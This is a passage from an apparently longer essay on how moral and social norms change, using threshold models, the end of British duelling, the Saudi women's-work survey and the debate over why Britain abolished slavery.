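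The second stage begins once enough members of the group have adopted the norm to reach a tipping point. For norms among states, Finnemore and Sikkink put this at roughly a third of all states. Some states matter more than others, since a ban on land mines would achieve little without countries that make or use them. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, supported such a ban, and by the end of the year more than 120 had signed a treaty. States may join at this stage because they want to look respectable, whether or not the original argument persuaded them. In the third stage people take the norm for granted. For example, hardly anyone in a democracy now debates whether women should vote.

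In this account, argument changes a norm indirectly, by persuading mainly the campaigners and their early converts. Argument continues after the tipping point, because people who break a norm have to explain themselves. The United States refused to give up its landmines in South Korea but gave reasons for keeping them. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that it recognised the norm without obeying it, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify.

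The life cycle describes norm change better than it explains it. It doesn't show why one campaign reaches the tipping point when many others fail, and a materialist can reply that the successful campaigns were those whose demands had come to require little material sacrifice. The life cycle also fits bad causes as well as good ones. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that norms of racial superiority and imperial rule were powerful because some groups sincerely thought them good.

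### The end of duelling in Britain

In early modern Europe, a gentleman who was insulted could restore his honour by challenging the other man to a duel. Some defenders argued that duelling made gentlemen polite to one another. Francis Bacon, then attorney general, attacked the practice in 1614, churches condemned it, and English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder. Yet the Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829, while he was prime minister. By the middle of the century, duelling had almost disappeared in Britain.

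The long delay fits Appiah's view that a change in honour, rather than a new moral argument, ended the practice. If many duellists already agreed with the critics, consistency reasoning could add little. To apply the inequality to the norm that a gentleman must fight when challenged, suppose the risk of death sets c at 3 and a devout man's belief that duelling is a sin sets m at −2. If the respect he gains from other gentlemen by fighting is worth 6 to him, the left side is 4 and he fights. If that respect later falls to 4, the left side falls to 2 and he refuses, although his moral beliefs haven't changed.

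Appiah, following the historian V. G. Kiernan, thinks duels became less respected because the aristocracy was losing status and middle-class men, such as businessmen and tradesmen, had begun to fight them too. A duel therefore no longer showed that a man belonged to a superior class. Newspapers and cartoons also made duellists look ridiculous. The ridicule may have been effective partly because of two centuries of criticism of duelling, though Appiah's account doesn't depend on that.

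Hopster and colleagues think pistols helped bring the middle class into duelling. Until the eighteenth century most duellists used swords, which few men outside the upper class owned or had learned to use. Pistols were easier to get, and they made duels less deadly, partly because early ones were inaccurate. Few men carried pistols, so duellists had to fetch them, which gave tempers time to cool and friends time to intervene. A man could also show courage by standing his opponent's fire and then shooting into the air.

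A simple material account would predict that duelling became more popular as it became safer, and for a while it may have. If Hopster and colleagues are right, greater safety helped to end duelling because it let in men whose participation made it worthless to aristocrats. A material change could therefore weaken a norm by making it easier to follow, which neither of the two accounts would predict.

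But the evidence for this story is thin. The historian Robert Shoemaker, whose work Hopster and colleagues rely on for much of their account, rejects the idea that duelling declined because the middle class took it up. He compared London duels from 1660 to 1724 with those from 1775 to 1800 and found that gentlemen fought the vast majority in both periods, although the share of other men rose. His figures stop about fifty years before duelling ended, so they can't show what happened in its final decades. Shoemaker instead thinks that people came to expect more gentleness and self-control from an honourable man, and that lawsuits and newspaper statements gave men other ways to defend their reputations.

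Shoemaker and Appiah agree that the meaning of honour changed but disagree about why. Saying that duelling ended because it was no longer honourable explains little unless we also know why people stopped honouring it. *The Dynamics of Moral Revolutions* (Eriksen, 2019) goes further and argues that honour codes can't explain what Appiah uses them to explain.

Argument may have affected what people considered honourable. In 1844, after an officer killed his brother-in-law in a duel, the British army changed its Articles of War to declare that honourable men could apologise for an insult and accept an apology. This addressed officers' fear of looking like cowards if they refused to fight. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that fines did little to stop duels in the American South because a gentleman who refused for fear of a fine looked weak. He thought barring duellists from public office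 was more promising, because a gentleman could then refuse out of duty to the public. Both measures gave men a reason to refuse that fitted their existing idea of honour. Appiah's case therefore shows that telling duellists killing was wrong had limited effect, but arguments about what honour required may have had more.

### Power and moral bias

Duellists mostly harmed one another, and each could expect to benefit if duelling stopped. It is harder to change a practice by argument when one group benefits from it and another suffers. According to Anderson, whose view Agnes Tam summarises in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, this is because people who can enforce their demands without answering to anyone find it difficult to tell what they want from what is right. They may bend the facts or the principle to suit themselves without noticing.

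Anderson's best example is the French philosopher and reformer Condorcet, who thought slavery violated human rights but wanted to end it over several decades. According to Tam, he imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge. Yet in Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that he demanded equal rights for women immediately, because their rights were being violated. Consistency reasoning should have exposed the contradiction, but Condorcet thought the cases differed in a relevant way, and nobody he had to answer to was in a position to tell him that he had imagined the difference.

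Anderson concludes that those who benefit from a practice rarely give it up until the people it harms contest it. They can do this by criticising the practice and by disrupting it, through strikes, boycotts, escapes or broken tools. This forces powerful people to listen and can give them evidence. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were better off than workers in the North. But as Anderson notes in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, slaves kept escaping to the North, while there was no similar flow of free workers to the South seeking to be enslaved. She compares such challenges to double-blind trials, which make a result more trustworthy by removing a known bias but don't guarantee that it is true. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson adds that societies can discover better norms through "experiments in living", in which they try out different rules and see how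 people fare under them.

Anderson's theory combines the argument and materialist accounts. An escape is evidence that slaves are unhappy, but it also costs the owner money, and a boycott is pressure even when the boycotters explain their reasons. If the powerful yield only once they can no longer enforce their wishes, a materialist can say that pressure, rather than argument, changed the norm. Anderson could answer that pressure gets the protesters a hearing and that reasons then determine what people come to believe. Testing that answer would require looking at what happens after the pressure stops, because people who had only given in should return to the old practice once it is safe.

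Protest can also make people less willing to listen. In *Can We Talk?*, Anderson observes that people who hear a moral concern as an attack on their group resist the facts to avoid shame and blame. A protest that shames the powerful may well sound like such an attack, so the contention she recommends could provoke this resistance.

Tam doubts that biased reasoning is always the main obstacle. In the British campaign against the slave trade, one of Anderson's own cases, most campaigners were white Britons, and Tam thinks they succeeded largely by appealing to national honour. She thinks people often know that a practice is wrong but go along with it because their group expects them to, so they need a reason to change together, as members of that group. Something similar may have happened with duelling, where arguments that addressed gentlemen as gentlemen seem to have worked better than sermons.

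A further objection is that Anderson's remedy leaves out anyone who can't protest, such as animals, infants and people not yet born. Victims don't always have to protest, because other people can act for them. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and Hopster and colleagues note that the European Union now strictly regulates experiments on animals. Still, these protections have not stopped factory farming, where the animals can't resist in any organised way and the industry has a great deal of money at stake. The people a safety norm protects are often in a similar position, because nobody knows in advance whom a rare accident will kill, so there may be no group of victims to protest until it has happened.

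## Why do norms often change suddenly after long periods of argument?

Critics attacked duelling in Britain for more than two centuries with little visible effect, and then it almost disappeared within a generation. A sudden change like this may have a sudden cause, such as a new law or technology. But a slow change in material conditions or convictions can also have a sudden effect when people watch one another before they act, so a norm may not weaken gradually even if argument persuades people one at a time.

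### The threshold

In the inequality m + s·p ≥ c, a person follows a norm once p, the share of others she expects to follow it, reaches her threshold:

p* = (c − m)/s

If c is 6, m is 2 and s is 8, her threshold is 0.5, so she waits until she expects half of the others to comply. Someone with a threshold above 1 refuses even if everyone else complies.

Cost and conviction affect the threshold only through the difference between them. With s at 8, either cutting her cost by 2 or raising her conviction by 2 lowers her threshold by 0.25. An observer who knows only when she changed her behaviour can't tell whether her cost fell or her conviction rose.

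### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of people he must see rioting before the benefits of joining seem to outweigh the risk of arrest. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

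If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the same man breaks the window but nobody joins him, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, yet newspapers would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

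The same reasoning applies to 100 people deciding whether to adopt a new norm. Suppose s is 10 for each of them and the norm has stalled with one follower because nobody has a threshold of 1 per cent. To restart it, one of the two people with a threshold of 2 per cent has to move to 1 per cent. If her cost fell by 0.1, or her conviction rose by 0.1, the number of followers would go from 1 to 100. Ninety-eight of those people would have changed their behaviour without any change in their own costs or convictions, and they could truthfully tell a historian that they did so because others were doing it.

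### Slow causes and sudden effects

Few real groups have such evenly spaced thresholds, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold at 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation. The riot never grew beyond about six people until the standard deviation passed about 12.2, when nearly all 100 joined.

He calculated this round by round. If a share r of the group has joined so far, the share in the next round is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when F(r) equals r. The same formula can be applied to a new norm, with the standard deviation fixed at 12.2 and the average threshold slowly falling instead.

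| Average threshold | Followers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 26 | 3 |
| 24 | 100 |

Suppose s is 10 and decades of argument raise everyone's conviction by 1.4. The average threshold falls from 40 to 26, but only three people adopt the norm. The cost of following the norm then falls by 0.2, which lowers the average to 24, and everyone adopts it. A historian might credit the fall in cost, although argument accounted for seven-eighths of the fall in the average threshold. If costs had fallen for decades and a pamphlet had then raised conviction by the last 0.2, the historian might credit the pamphlet. The size of a change therefore doesn't reveal its cause. We also need evidence of what people believed, and what following the norm would have cost them, in the years when behavior barely changed.

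These sharp tipping points depend partly on the assumption that people always act exactly on their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes joined too early or held back too long, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. They drew groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds at its critical point. Without errors, nearly everyone took part in about a quarter of the groups, and participation failed to spread in the rest. With errors, participation became almost universal within about 25 rounds, because people who acted out of turn filled the gaps between thresholds. But groups of ten were still nearly as unpredictable. A large population that is ready for a new norm may therefore need only time to adopt it, while an industry with ten firms could fail to change because it lacks one firm with the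 right threshold.

Threshold models have also predicted norm change well in the laboratory. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) set up small societies whose members gradually came to prefer something other than the existing norm. Members weighed the benefit of deviating against the penalty for being out of step with others. A threshold model accurately predicted norm change in 96 per cent of these societies. When members could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. Helping them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change made them more likely to abandon these norms.

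### Hidden dissent

A person can only guess how many others would support her, and people often hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Suppose 60 of 100 villagers privately oppose a norm but only five admit it. A woman who would speak out if she knew of 20 other opponents sees five and keeps quiet. Her silence helps silence a neighbour who would speak out if he knew of six. Support for the norm looks overwhelming, although most of the village is against it.

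Kuran used this idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised so many people. Psychologists call the resulting mistake about other people's opinions pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, cite a 1968 survey in which most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

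If people hide their dissent, argument may persuade most of a group long before anyone's behaviour changes. The event that sets off the change, such as a demonstration or an election, might persuade nobody and only show people how many others already agree. Earlier hidden dissent is difficult to establish afterwards, because people who were loyal to a fallen regime have good reason to claim that they secretly opposed it. Researchers therefore need to measure private opinion while the old norm is still in force.

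### What Saudi men thought other men thought

In October 2017, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. By custom, Saudi husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. The men attended sessions of about 30 people from the same area, and the average man knew 15 of the others in the room. In the anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that 63 per cent of the others agreed. Although the closest guess won a prize, 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

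The economists then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man chose between a $5 gift card and a service that would send his wife job openings. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32.0 per cent chose the job service, compared with 23.5 per cent of those who had not. The increase came from men who had guessed too low, whose rate rose from 21 to 34 per cent. The rate did not rise among men who had guessed too high, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

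Three to five months later, the economists reached about three-quarters of the men by telephone.

| What the men reported about their wives | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The differences in applications and interviews were statistically significant, but the difference in employment was not. The economists also worked with a survey company that offered about 300 women a choice between telephoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. The company told some of the women that, in a national survey, 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. This information raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to about 33 per cent.

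Most of the husbands already thought women should be allowed to work, so the true figure can't have worked by persuading them of that. The effect was about as large among these men alone as in the whole group. Among the 65 who had opposed women working, the share choosing the job service rose by about 11 percentage points from a base of 11 per cent, but the group was too small to rule out chance. The economists didn't ask these men for their opinions again, so some may have changed their minds, or they may only have stopped worrying about what the neighbours would say.

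The survey result mainly lowered s in the inequality for the old norm that a wife stays at home, because a husband who broke the norm now expected less disapproval. The result was an argument in the broad sense that it gave people evidence, but the evidence was about other men's opinions and gave no reason to think the norm was wrong.

The experiment doesn't show why 87 per cent of the men held this view. Argument may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted a second income. Private support had been high for years. In a 2010–11 survey, 79 per cent of Saudi men in the same age group supported women working outside the home. Yet in a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4 per cent had a wife who did so.

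Most men in another national survey said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Those who often discussed it were much better at judging what other men thought. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that public argument can weaken a norm by revealing opinions, even if nobody changes his mind.

Learning how many others support a change can lead a person to act only if her threshold for acting lies between the share of support she had assumed and the true share. More than two-thirds of the men who saw the true figure still took the gift card. Some may have wanted near-unanimous approval before acting, and others may have had wives who didn't want a job.

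### A committed minority

A norm can also change when no one is hiding an opinion. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, each member played with a random partner. Both saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. Each player won 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't (*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). Players saw only their partner's answer, but every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept doing so whatever the others did.

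In five groups, confederates made up no more than 21 per cent of the members, and the old name survived. By the last round, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary players in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent of the members, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary players switched to the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

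Earlier estimates of the minority needed to overturn a convention had ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Centola and colleagues don't claim that their 25 per cent threshold holds everywhere. In their computer model, people choose the name they have seen most often in their last 12 encounters. The minority has to reach about 40 per cent if people remember 100 encounters instead, but less than 10 per cent is enough if they value the new name twice as much as the old one. Persuading people that a new convention is better, or making it more rewarding, could therefore greatly reduce the number of committed campaigners needed.

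The experiment involved no persuasion, because the players couldn't exchange reasons and had no cause to think one name better than another. The confederates succeeded by changing which name the players expected others to use. This supports one part of the claim that argument changes norms indirectly, namely that a committed few can get everyone else to switch. It doesn't show that argument can produce the committed few, because the researchers supplied them.

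Contested norms also differ from the names for photographs in the experiment. Nobody in the experiment thought the old name was morally right or made a living from it. Once most players had switched, anyone who held out lost money, whereas a firm may profit most from breaking a safety norm when all its rivals follow it.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, doubt that people need to weigh costs and benefits to follow norms. They think people mostly do whatever someone like them usually does in such a situation, continuing a familiar pattern much as a language model continues a text. On this view, norms that people can't put into words change through repetition, and a sound argument against such a norm works no better than an unsound one. The paper presents no new experimental data, but the players' behaviour is compatible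 with the theory, since someone acting from habit would also type the name he had met most often. If Leibo and colleagues are right, argument has to persuade a few people to behave differently for long enough that others get used to it.

### When agreement is enough

Suppose twelve competing firms are considering a safety norm, and for each firm c is 5, m is 1 and s is 6. The threshold is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, so a firm complies if it expects at least eight of its eleven rivals to comply. If no rivals comply, the left side of the inequality is 1, which is less than 5, so the firm stays out. If all of them comply, the left side is 7, so the firm complies too. Either situation can last indefinitely. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding about such groups was that they can have more than one equilibrium.

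These firms can move from no compliance to full compliance without anyone caring more about safety. They only need credible assurance that enough of the others will comply, which they might get by signing a joint agreement and letting inspectors check it. A firm's promise is believable because it prefers to comply as long as it expects the others to. The political scientist Gerry Mackie thinks Chinese families used public pledges in a similar way to give up foot-binding.

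Now suppose the precaution is more expensive and c is 9, as it might be for AI developers who expect to lose customers to a rival while they run extra tests. The threshold is (9 − 1)/6, or 1.33. Even if all eleven rivals comply, the left side reaches only 7, so the firm does better by breaking the norm. It might still sign an agreement, since signing is easy, but its rivals would have no reason to believe it. If every firm would still be better off with everyone complying, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

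| Situation | c | m | s | Threshold | Can assurance be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Expensive precaution | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1.33 | No |
| Expensive, with stronger conviction | 9 | 4 | 6 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Expensive, with stronger sanctions from others | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Precaution becomes cheaper | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 | Yes |

If argument raises m from 1 to 4, the threshold falls to 0.83. An agreement then becomes possible where none could have worked before, although no firm would comply alone, because 4 is still far below 9. The agreement would be fragile, since each firm would need to expect at least ten of its eleven rivals to comply, and two defections would end it.

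Real firms differ in their costs. Suppose complying costs most of the twelve firms 5, but costs a few of them 9, and those few refuse. If three firms refuse, each of the other nine still sees eight of its eleven rivals comply, which is 73 per cent, and the norm survives. If a fourth refuses, each of the remaining eight sees only seven rivals comply, or 64 per cent, so all eight stop complying. A campaigner in that industry would gain nothing by repeating the safety case to the eight willing firms, and should try to lower the cost for one of the other four or raise its conviction.

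## Did argument or economic interest end British slavery?

In the 1790s, British ships carried about half of the enslaved Africans whom Europeans took across the Atlantic, and British planters in the Caribbean grew sugar with slave labour. By 1838, Parliament had banned the trade, freed the slaves in the Caribbean colonies and sent the navy after other countries' slave ships. These decisions followed a mass campaign of moral argument, which seems to support the view that argument ended British slavery. But if slavery had already become unprofitable, Parliament gave up little, and the campaign may have mattered less than its members believed.

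### From the first committee to emancipation

According to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all believed nobody could change it. In May 1787, twelve men in London, most of them Quakers, formed a committee to persuade Parliament to abolish the trade. They did not campaign against slavery itself, because they expected it to decline once planters could buy no new slaves. That December, by one historian's estimate in The New York Review of Books, two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed a petition against the trade. Campaigners circulated a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* showing 454 people laid out in its hold. Supporters gave up slave-grown sugar, and in 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions. The Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled, and the French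 Revolution made conservatives wary of any popular movement. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807.

Slavery continued in the colonies. As the historian Christopher Leslie Brown told Asterisk, campaigners first wanted a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, then milder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and only later immediate emancipation. Just after Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans stopped work, and some burned plantations. Colonial troops and courts killed hundreds of them. The Reform Act of 1832 brought more abolitionists into the Commons, and in 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation.

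Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that summer. It freed nearly 800,000 people from August 1834, but most had to keep working for their old owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and paid the slaves nothing. More than 45,000 owners received a share, according to a book review by the politics lecturer Robert Marshall.

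### Williams and the declining colonies

Until the 1940s, British historians mostly described abolition as a moral triumph. Eric Williams attacked this view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution, and that Britain then abolished slavery because its Caribbean colonies were losing their value. In his account, the colonies' long decline began with American independence. Planters had exhausted soil and heavy debts, and they survived only because British law gave them a protected market in Britain, which encouraged them to grow more sugar than the country could use. Manufacturers who wanted free trade had no reason to keep supporting them, and so "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation". Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda, but he thought it succeeded because economic interests had turned against the planters.

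It is hard to say exactly how much Williams was claiming, because he moves between a strong and a weak version of his thesis, as Brandon (2017) points out in *From Williams's Thesis to Williams Thesis*. In the strong version, slavery had to end because modern industry was incompatible with it, which makes the abolitionist campaign unnecessary. In the weak version, economic change created conditions in which abolitionists could win, so their campaign could still have been necessary.

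Williams's 1938 dissertation, from which the book grew, pays more attention to how economic interests affected votes. Abolitionists told Parliament that the slave trade was bad policy as well as wrong, because they had to win over men who thought mainly about money. In 1806, for example, they secured a ban on supplying slaves to foreign and newly captured colonies, which they could present as a way to weaken Britain's rivals. In the inequality m + s·p ≥ c, they were trying both to raise m, legislators' conviction that the trade was wrong, and to lower legislators' estimate of c, the cost of giving it up. Appealing to economic interests was a form of persuasion, so the economic reasons in the debates don't show that persuasion was unimportant.

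### Drescher's trade figures

The American historian Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were not in decline when Parliament acted. Using overseas trade statistics, which Williams had also relied on, he found that British trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, draws on his figures and later research. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Britain had also just captured fertile land in Trinidad and Demerara that planters could have cultivated if they had been able to buy more slaves.

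The decline came after the ban. Over the next 35 years, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while competing slave economies more than tripled theirs. One reason was that deaths outnumbered births on British plantations. Without new captives, the slave population fell between 1807 and 1834 by about 11 per cent in Jamaica and 25 per cent in the newer sugar colonies. Drescher therefore reversed Williams's order of events. He thought public pressure had forced the government to damage a thriving part of its own economy, which he called econocide.

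Most historians accepted this reply. But rising trade doesn't prove that planters were making good profits, because they could have sold more sugar at a lower price and still ended up poorer.

### Ryden's sugar prices

Williams and Drescher had used sugar prices from London. During the wars with France, those prices included the cost of extra sailors, cannon and insurance, and government borrowing was driving up prices in general. Ryden, in *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001), looked instead at what planters received for sugar in Jamaica. Jamaican law required many estate managers to swear to their output before a magistrate, and some also recorded local sales. After correcting for inflation, Ryden found that the price fell by more than 40 per cent between 1795 and 1807, so a planter would have had to sell at least two-thirds more sugar to bring in as much as before.

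Starting in 1795 makes the fall look larger, because sugar was unusually expensive that year after a slave revolution wrecked production in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Most of the prices also come from a single parish. But planters at the time also complained of a glut, and Ryden argues that their methods had not improved nearly enough for lower costs to explain such a steep fall. The two sets of figures are compatible, since planters could have shipped record amounts of sugar while earning less on each cask.

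In his later book *West Indian slavery and British abolition, 1783-1807*, Ryden argues that trouble in the sugar economy after 1799 gave the abolitionists the extra support they needed. This claim is more modest than the strong version of Williams's thesis, and more plausible. A glut could make MPs less worried about limiting the supply of slaves, but it doesn't explain why they banned the slave trade instead of lowering the duty on sugar or letting distillers use it in place of grain, as planters wanted. MPs could turn to abolition as a remedy because campaigners had been proposing it for twenty years. As in the threshold models, a late fall in costs could have completed a change that argument had mostly prepared.

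### What survives of Williams

Williams's view that slavery helped Britain industrialise has held up better than his explanation of abolition. In *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution* (2023), the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson largely support it, though they don't claim that slavery caused the Industrial Revolution. According to Marshall, who reviewed the book, they show how sugar and tobacco created demand for manufactured goods, from sugar basins to snuff boxes, and how the slave trade helped develop banking and insurance. They also estimate that imports of colonial sugar and cotton saved Britain more than 8.1 million acres of its own land. Marshall objects that they neglect what Britain spent on wars over its colonies. Like Williams, they say little about the antislavery campaign, so their book explains slavery's economic value to Britain better than it explains abolition.

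The economic historian Gavin Wright (2020), in *Slavery and Anglo‐American capitalism revisited*, defends part of the second thesis too. He explains in *Tawney Lecture 2019* that slave economies bought most of Britain's exported cotton goods in the eighteenth century. After 1815, as shipping became safer and cheaper, British manufacturers found customers all over the world. Slavery was still very profitable for slaveholders, but it no longer seemed essential to the national economy.

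If Wright is right, the change helps to explain how Parliament was able to free the slaves in 1833, but it came too late to explain the 1807 ban on the slave trade. It also fits the fact that Lancashire's mills depended on cotton grown by American slaves until the 1860s and no British government stopped them from buying it. The slaves Britain freed were those under its own law, whose labour mattered less and less to its factories.

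### What Britain paid

After 1807, Britain also tried to end other countries' slave trades. At the peak of this effort, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on antislavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed roughly 150,000 people.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against slavery led to about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease, and cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

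| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including goods supplied to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |

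The rows add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have counted those exports as part of the slave trade.

Only the first three rows, which total 0.22 per cent of income, fell on the public finances. Rich countries gave about the same share in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. Most of the total is business that Britain would supposedly have done if it had kept trading in slaves. The estimate depends on how large that trade would have become, which nobody can observe.

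Still, many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to sell fewer knives in Africa. In 1833, the government projected that compensating the owners would require a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for ten years, at a time when voters wanted tax cuts. The abolitionists' more hopeful forecasts also proved wrong. Other countries didn't follow Britain's example, and sugar grown by free workers cost more than sugar grown by slaves. Yet in 1850 the Commons voted down a motion to withdraw the African squadron.

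Britons were less willing to oppose slavery by paying more for sugar. Until 1846, high duties kept out slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, at a cost to consumers of at least £5 million a year. Kaufmann and Pape treat this as a sacrifice for the antislavery cause, although the duties also protected British planters. Parliament then began to equalise the duties, and Britons bought cheap slave-grown sugar in huge quantities.

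The results of the patrols are also disputed. The historian David Eltis estimates that about 290,000 more Africans would have crossed the Atlantic as slaves without British pressure, according to The New York Review of Books. Around 2.25 million still arrived between 1811 and 1860. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, because they count Brazil's decision in 1850 and Cuba's in 1867 to enforce their bans on slave imports, both of which followed British coercion. Whichever measure is better, Britain changed these countries' conduct mainly through treaties, bribes and force, including warships sent into Brazilian waters in 1850, rather than by persuasion. Moral conviction in Britain thus led to material losses for slave traders abroad.

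### A minority with the casting vote

Members of Parliament didn't all have to share the campaigners' convictions for abolition to pass. Kaufmann and Pape trace the demand for it mainly to Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, and to evangelicals within it. Many of them believed God would punish England for its sins, including slavery. They associated planters with the aristocrats and bishops who excluded people like them from power. Fighting slavery abroad was therefore part of a campaign to reform England, which helps explain why they would pay so much to benefit strangers.

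The three largest denominations of Dissenters made up only about 3.5 per cent of English adults in 1807 and about 6 per cent by the mid-1830s. But British politics was finely balanced, and the main parties sometimes needed their support. In 1807, the ruling elite hoped that abolition would improve its tarnished reputation. In 1832, Dissenters and other abolitionists gave the Whigs their margin of victory and could demand emancipation in return. Kaufmann and Pape call such a bargain a "saintly logroll", after logrolling, the trading of votes on one issue for votes on another.

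This makes argument an indirect cause. It persuaded a minority, and elections gave politicians an interest in pleasing that minority. Politicians had this interest only because many voters cared about slavery, and those voters were not protecting their own incomes. This holds even if, as a materialist could say, the politicians simply did what kept them in office.

The petitions suggest that support extended far beyond the Dissenters. In 1833, signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against it by more than 250 to one. But signing a petition takes little effort, and Parliament could ignore even very large petitions, as it did with those against giving Catholics full political rights. Popular support probably made emancipation a safe promise for politicians, but turning it into law also took the Whigs' obligations to their voters and the £20 million in compensation to slave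 owners.

The Jamaican revolt helped convince MPs that Britain might lose the colonies if it kept slavery, and news of the reprisals strengthened the moral case. Elizabeth Anderson's claim that powerful people seldom give up a practice until its victims contest it fits 1833 better than 1807. The payment to owners was a negotiated deal that lowered the cost of emancipation for the people most able to obstruct it, though it presumably persuaded few of them that they had done anything wrong.

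### Why the campaign began when it did

People had criticised slavery for centuries before 1787, so the quality of the arguments can't explain the timing. Several historians and philosophers have tried to explain what made Britons ready to act on those arguments.

Thomas Haskell gave the credit to markets in *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), but not because they made slavery unprofitable. He noted that most of us know strangers are starving abroad, and we could sell our possessions, fly out and save some of them. We are sad that they die, yet we rarely feel that we have killed them. Haskell thought people feel responsible for a distant evil only if they believe that helping strangers is right, see themselves as causally involved, know a way to stop the evil, and find that way so ordinary that not using it would break their usual habits.

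Long-distance trade could supply the last three conditions. A merchant who signed contracts with people overseas had to keep promises, plan years ahead and consider the remote effects of what he did. Someone with these habits could more easily see that buying sugar helped pay for slave ships, and that a boycott or petition might stop them. On this account, a material change made people more receptive to an old argument without giving them a new economic interest in abolition.

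The historian David Brion Davis objected that Haskell's argument doesn't explain why reformers felt responsible for slaves in Jamaica sooner than for children in English mills. He suggested that condemning slavery made wage labour look acceptable, whether or not reformers intended it. The Netherlands is also a difficult case for Haskell, because the Dutch had been trading around the world for two centuries but had no comparable mass movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. Markets may have been necessary for the British campaign, but they were not enough to produce it.

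Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) gives a more local explanation. He thinks many Britons already disapproved of slavery but had little reason to act, since almost everyone with power in the empire gained from it. The dispute with the American colonies made slavery a subject of public argument. When Americans complained of British tyranny in the 1770s, Britons replied that slave owners had no right to lecture anyone about liberty, and Americans blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves. Brown told Asterisk that each side could use slavery to shame the other only because both knew there was something shameful about it.

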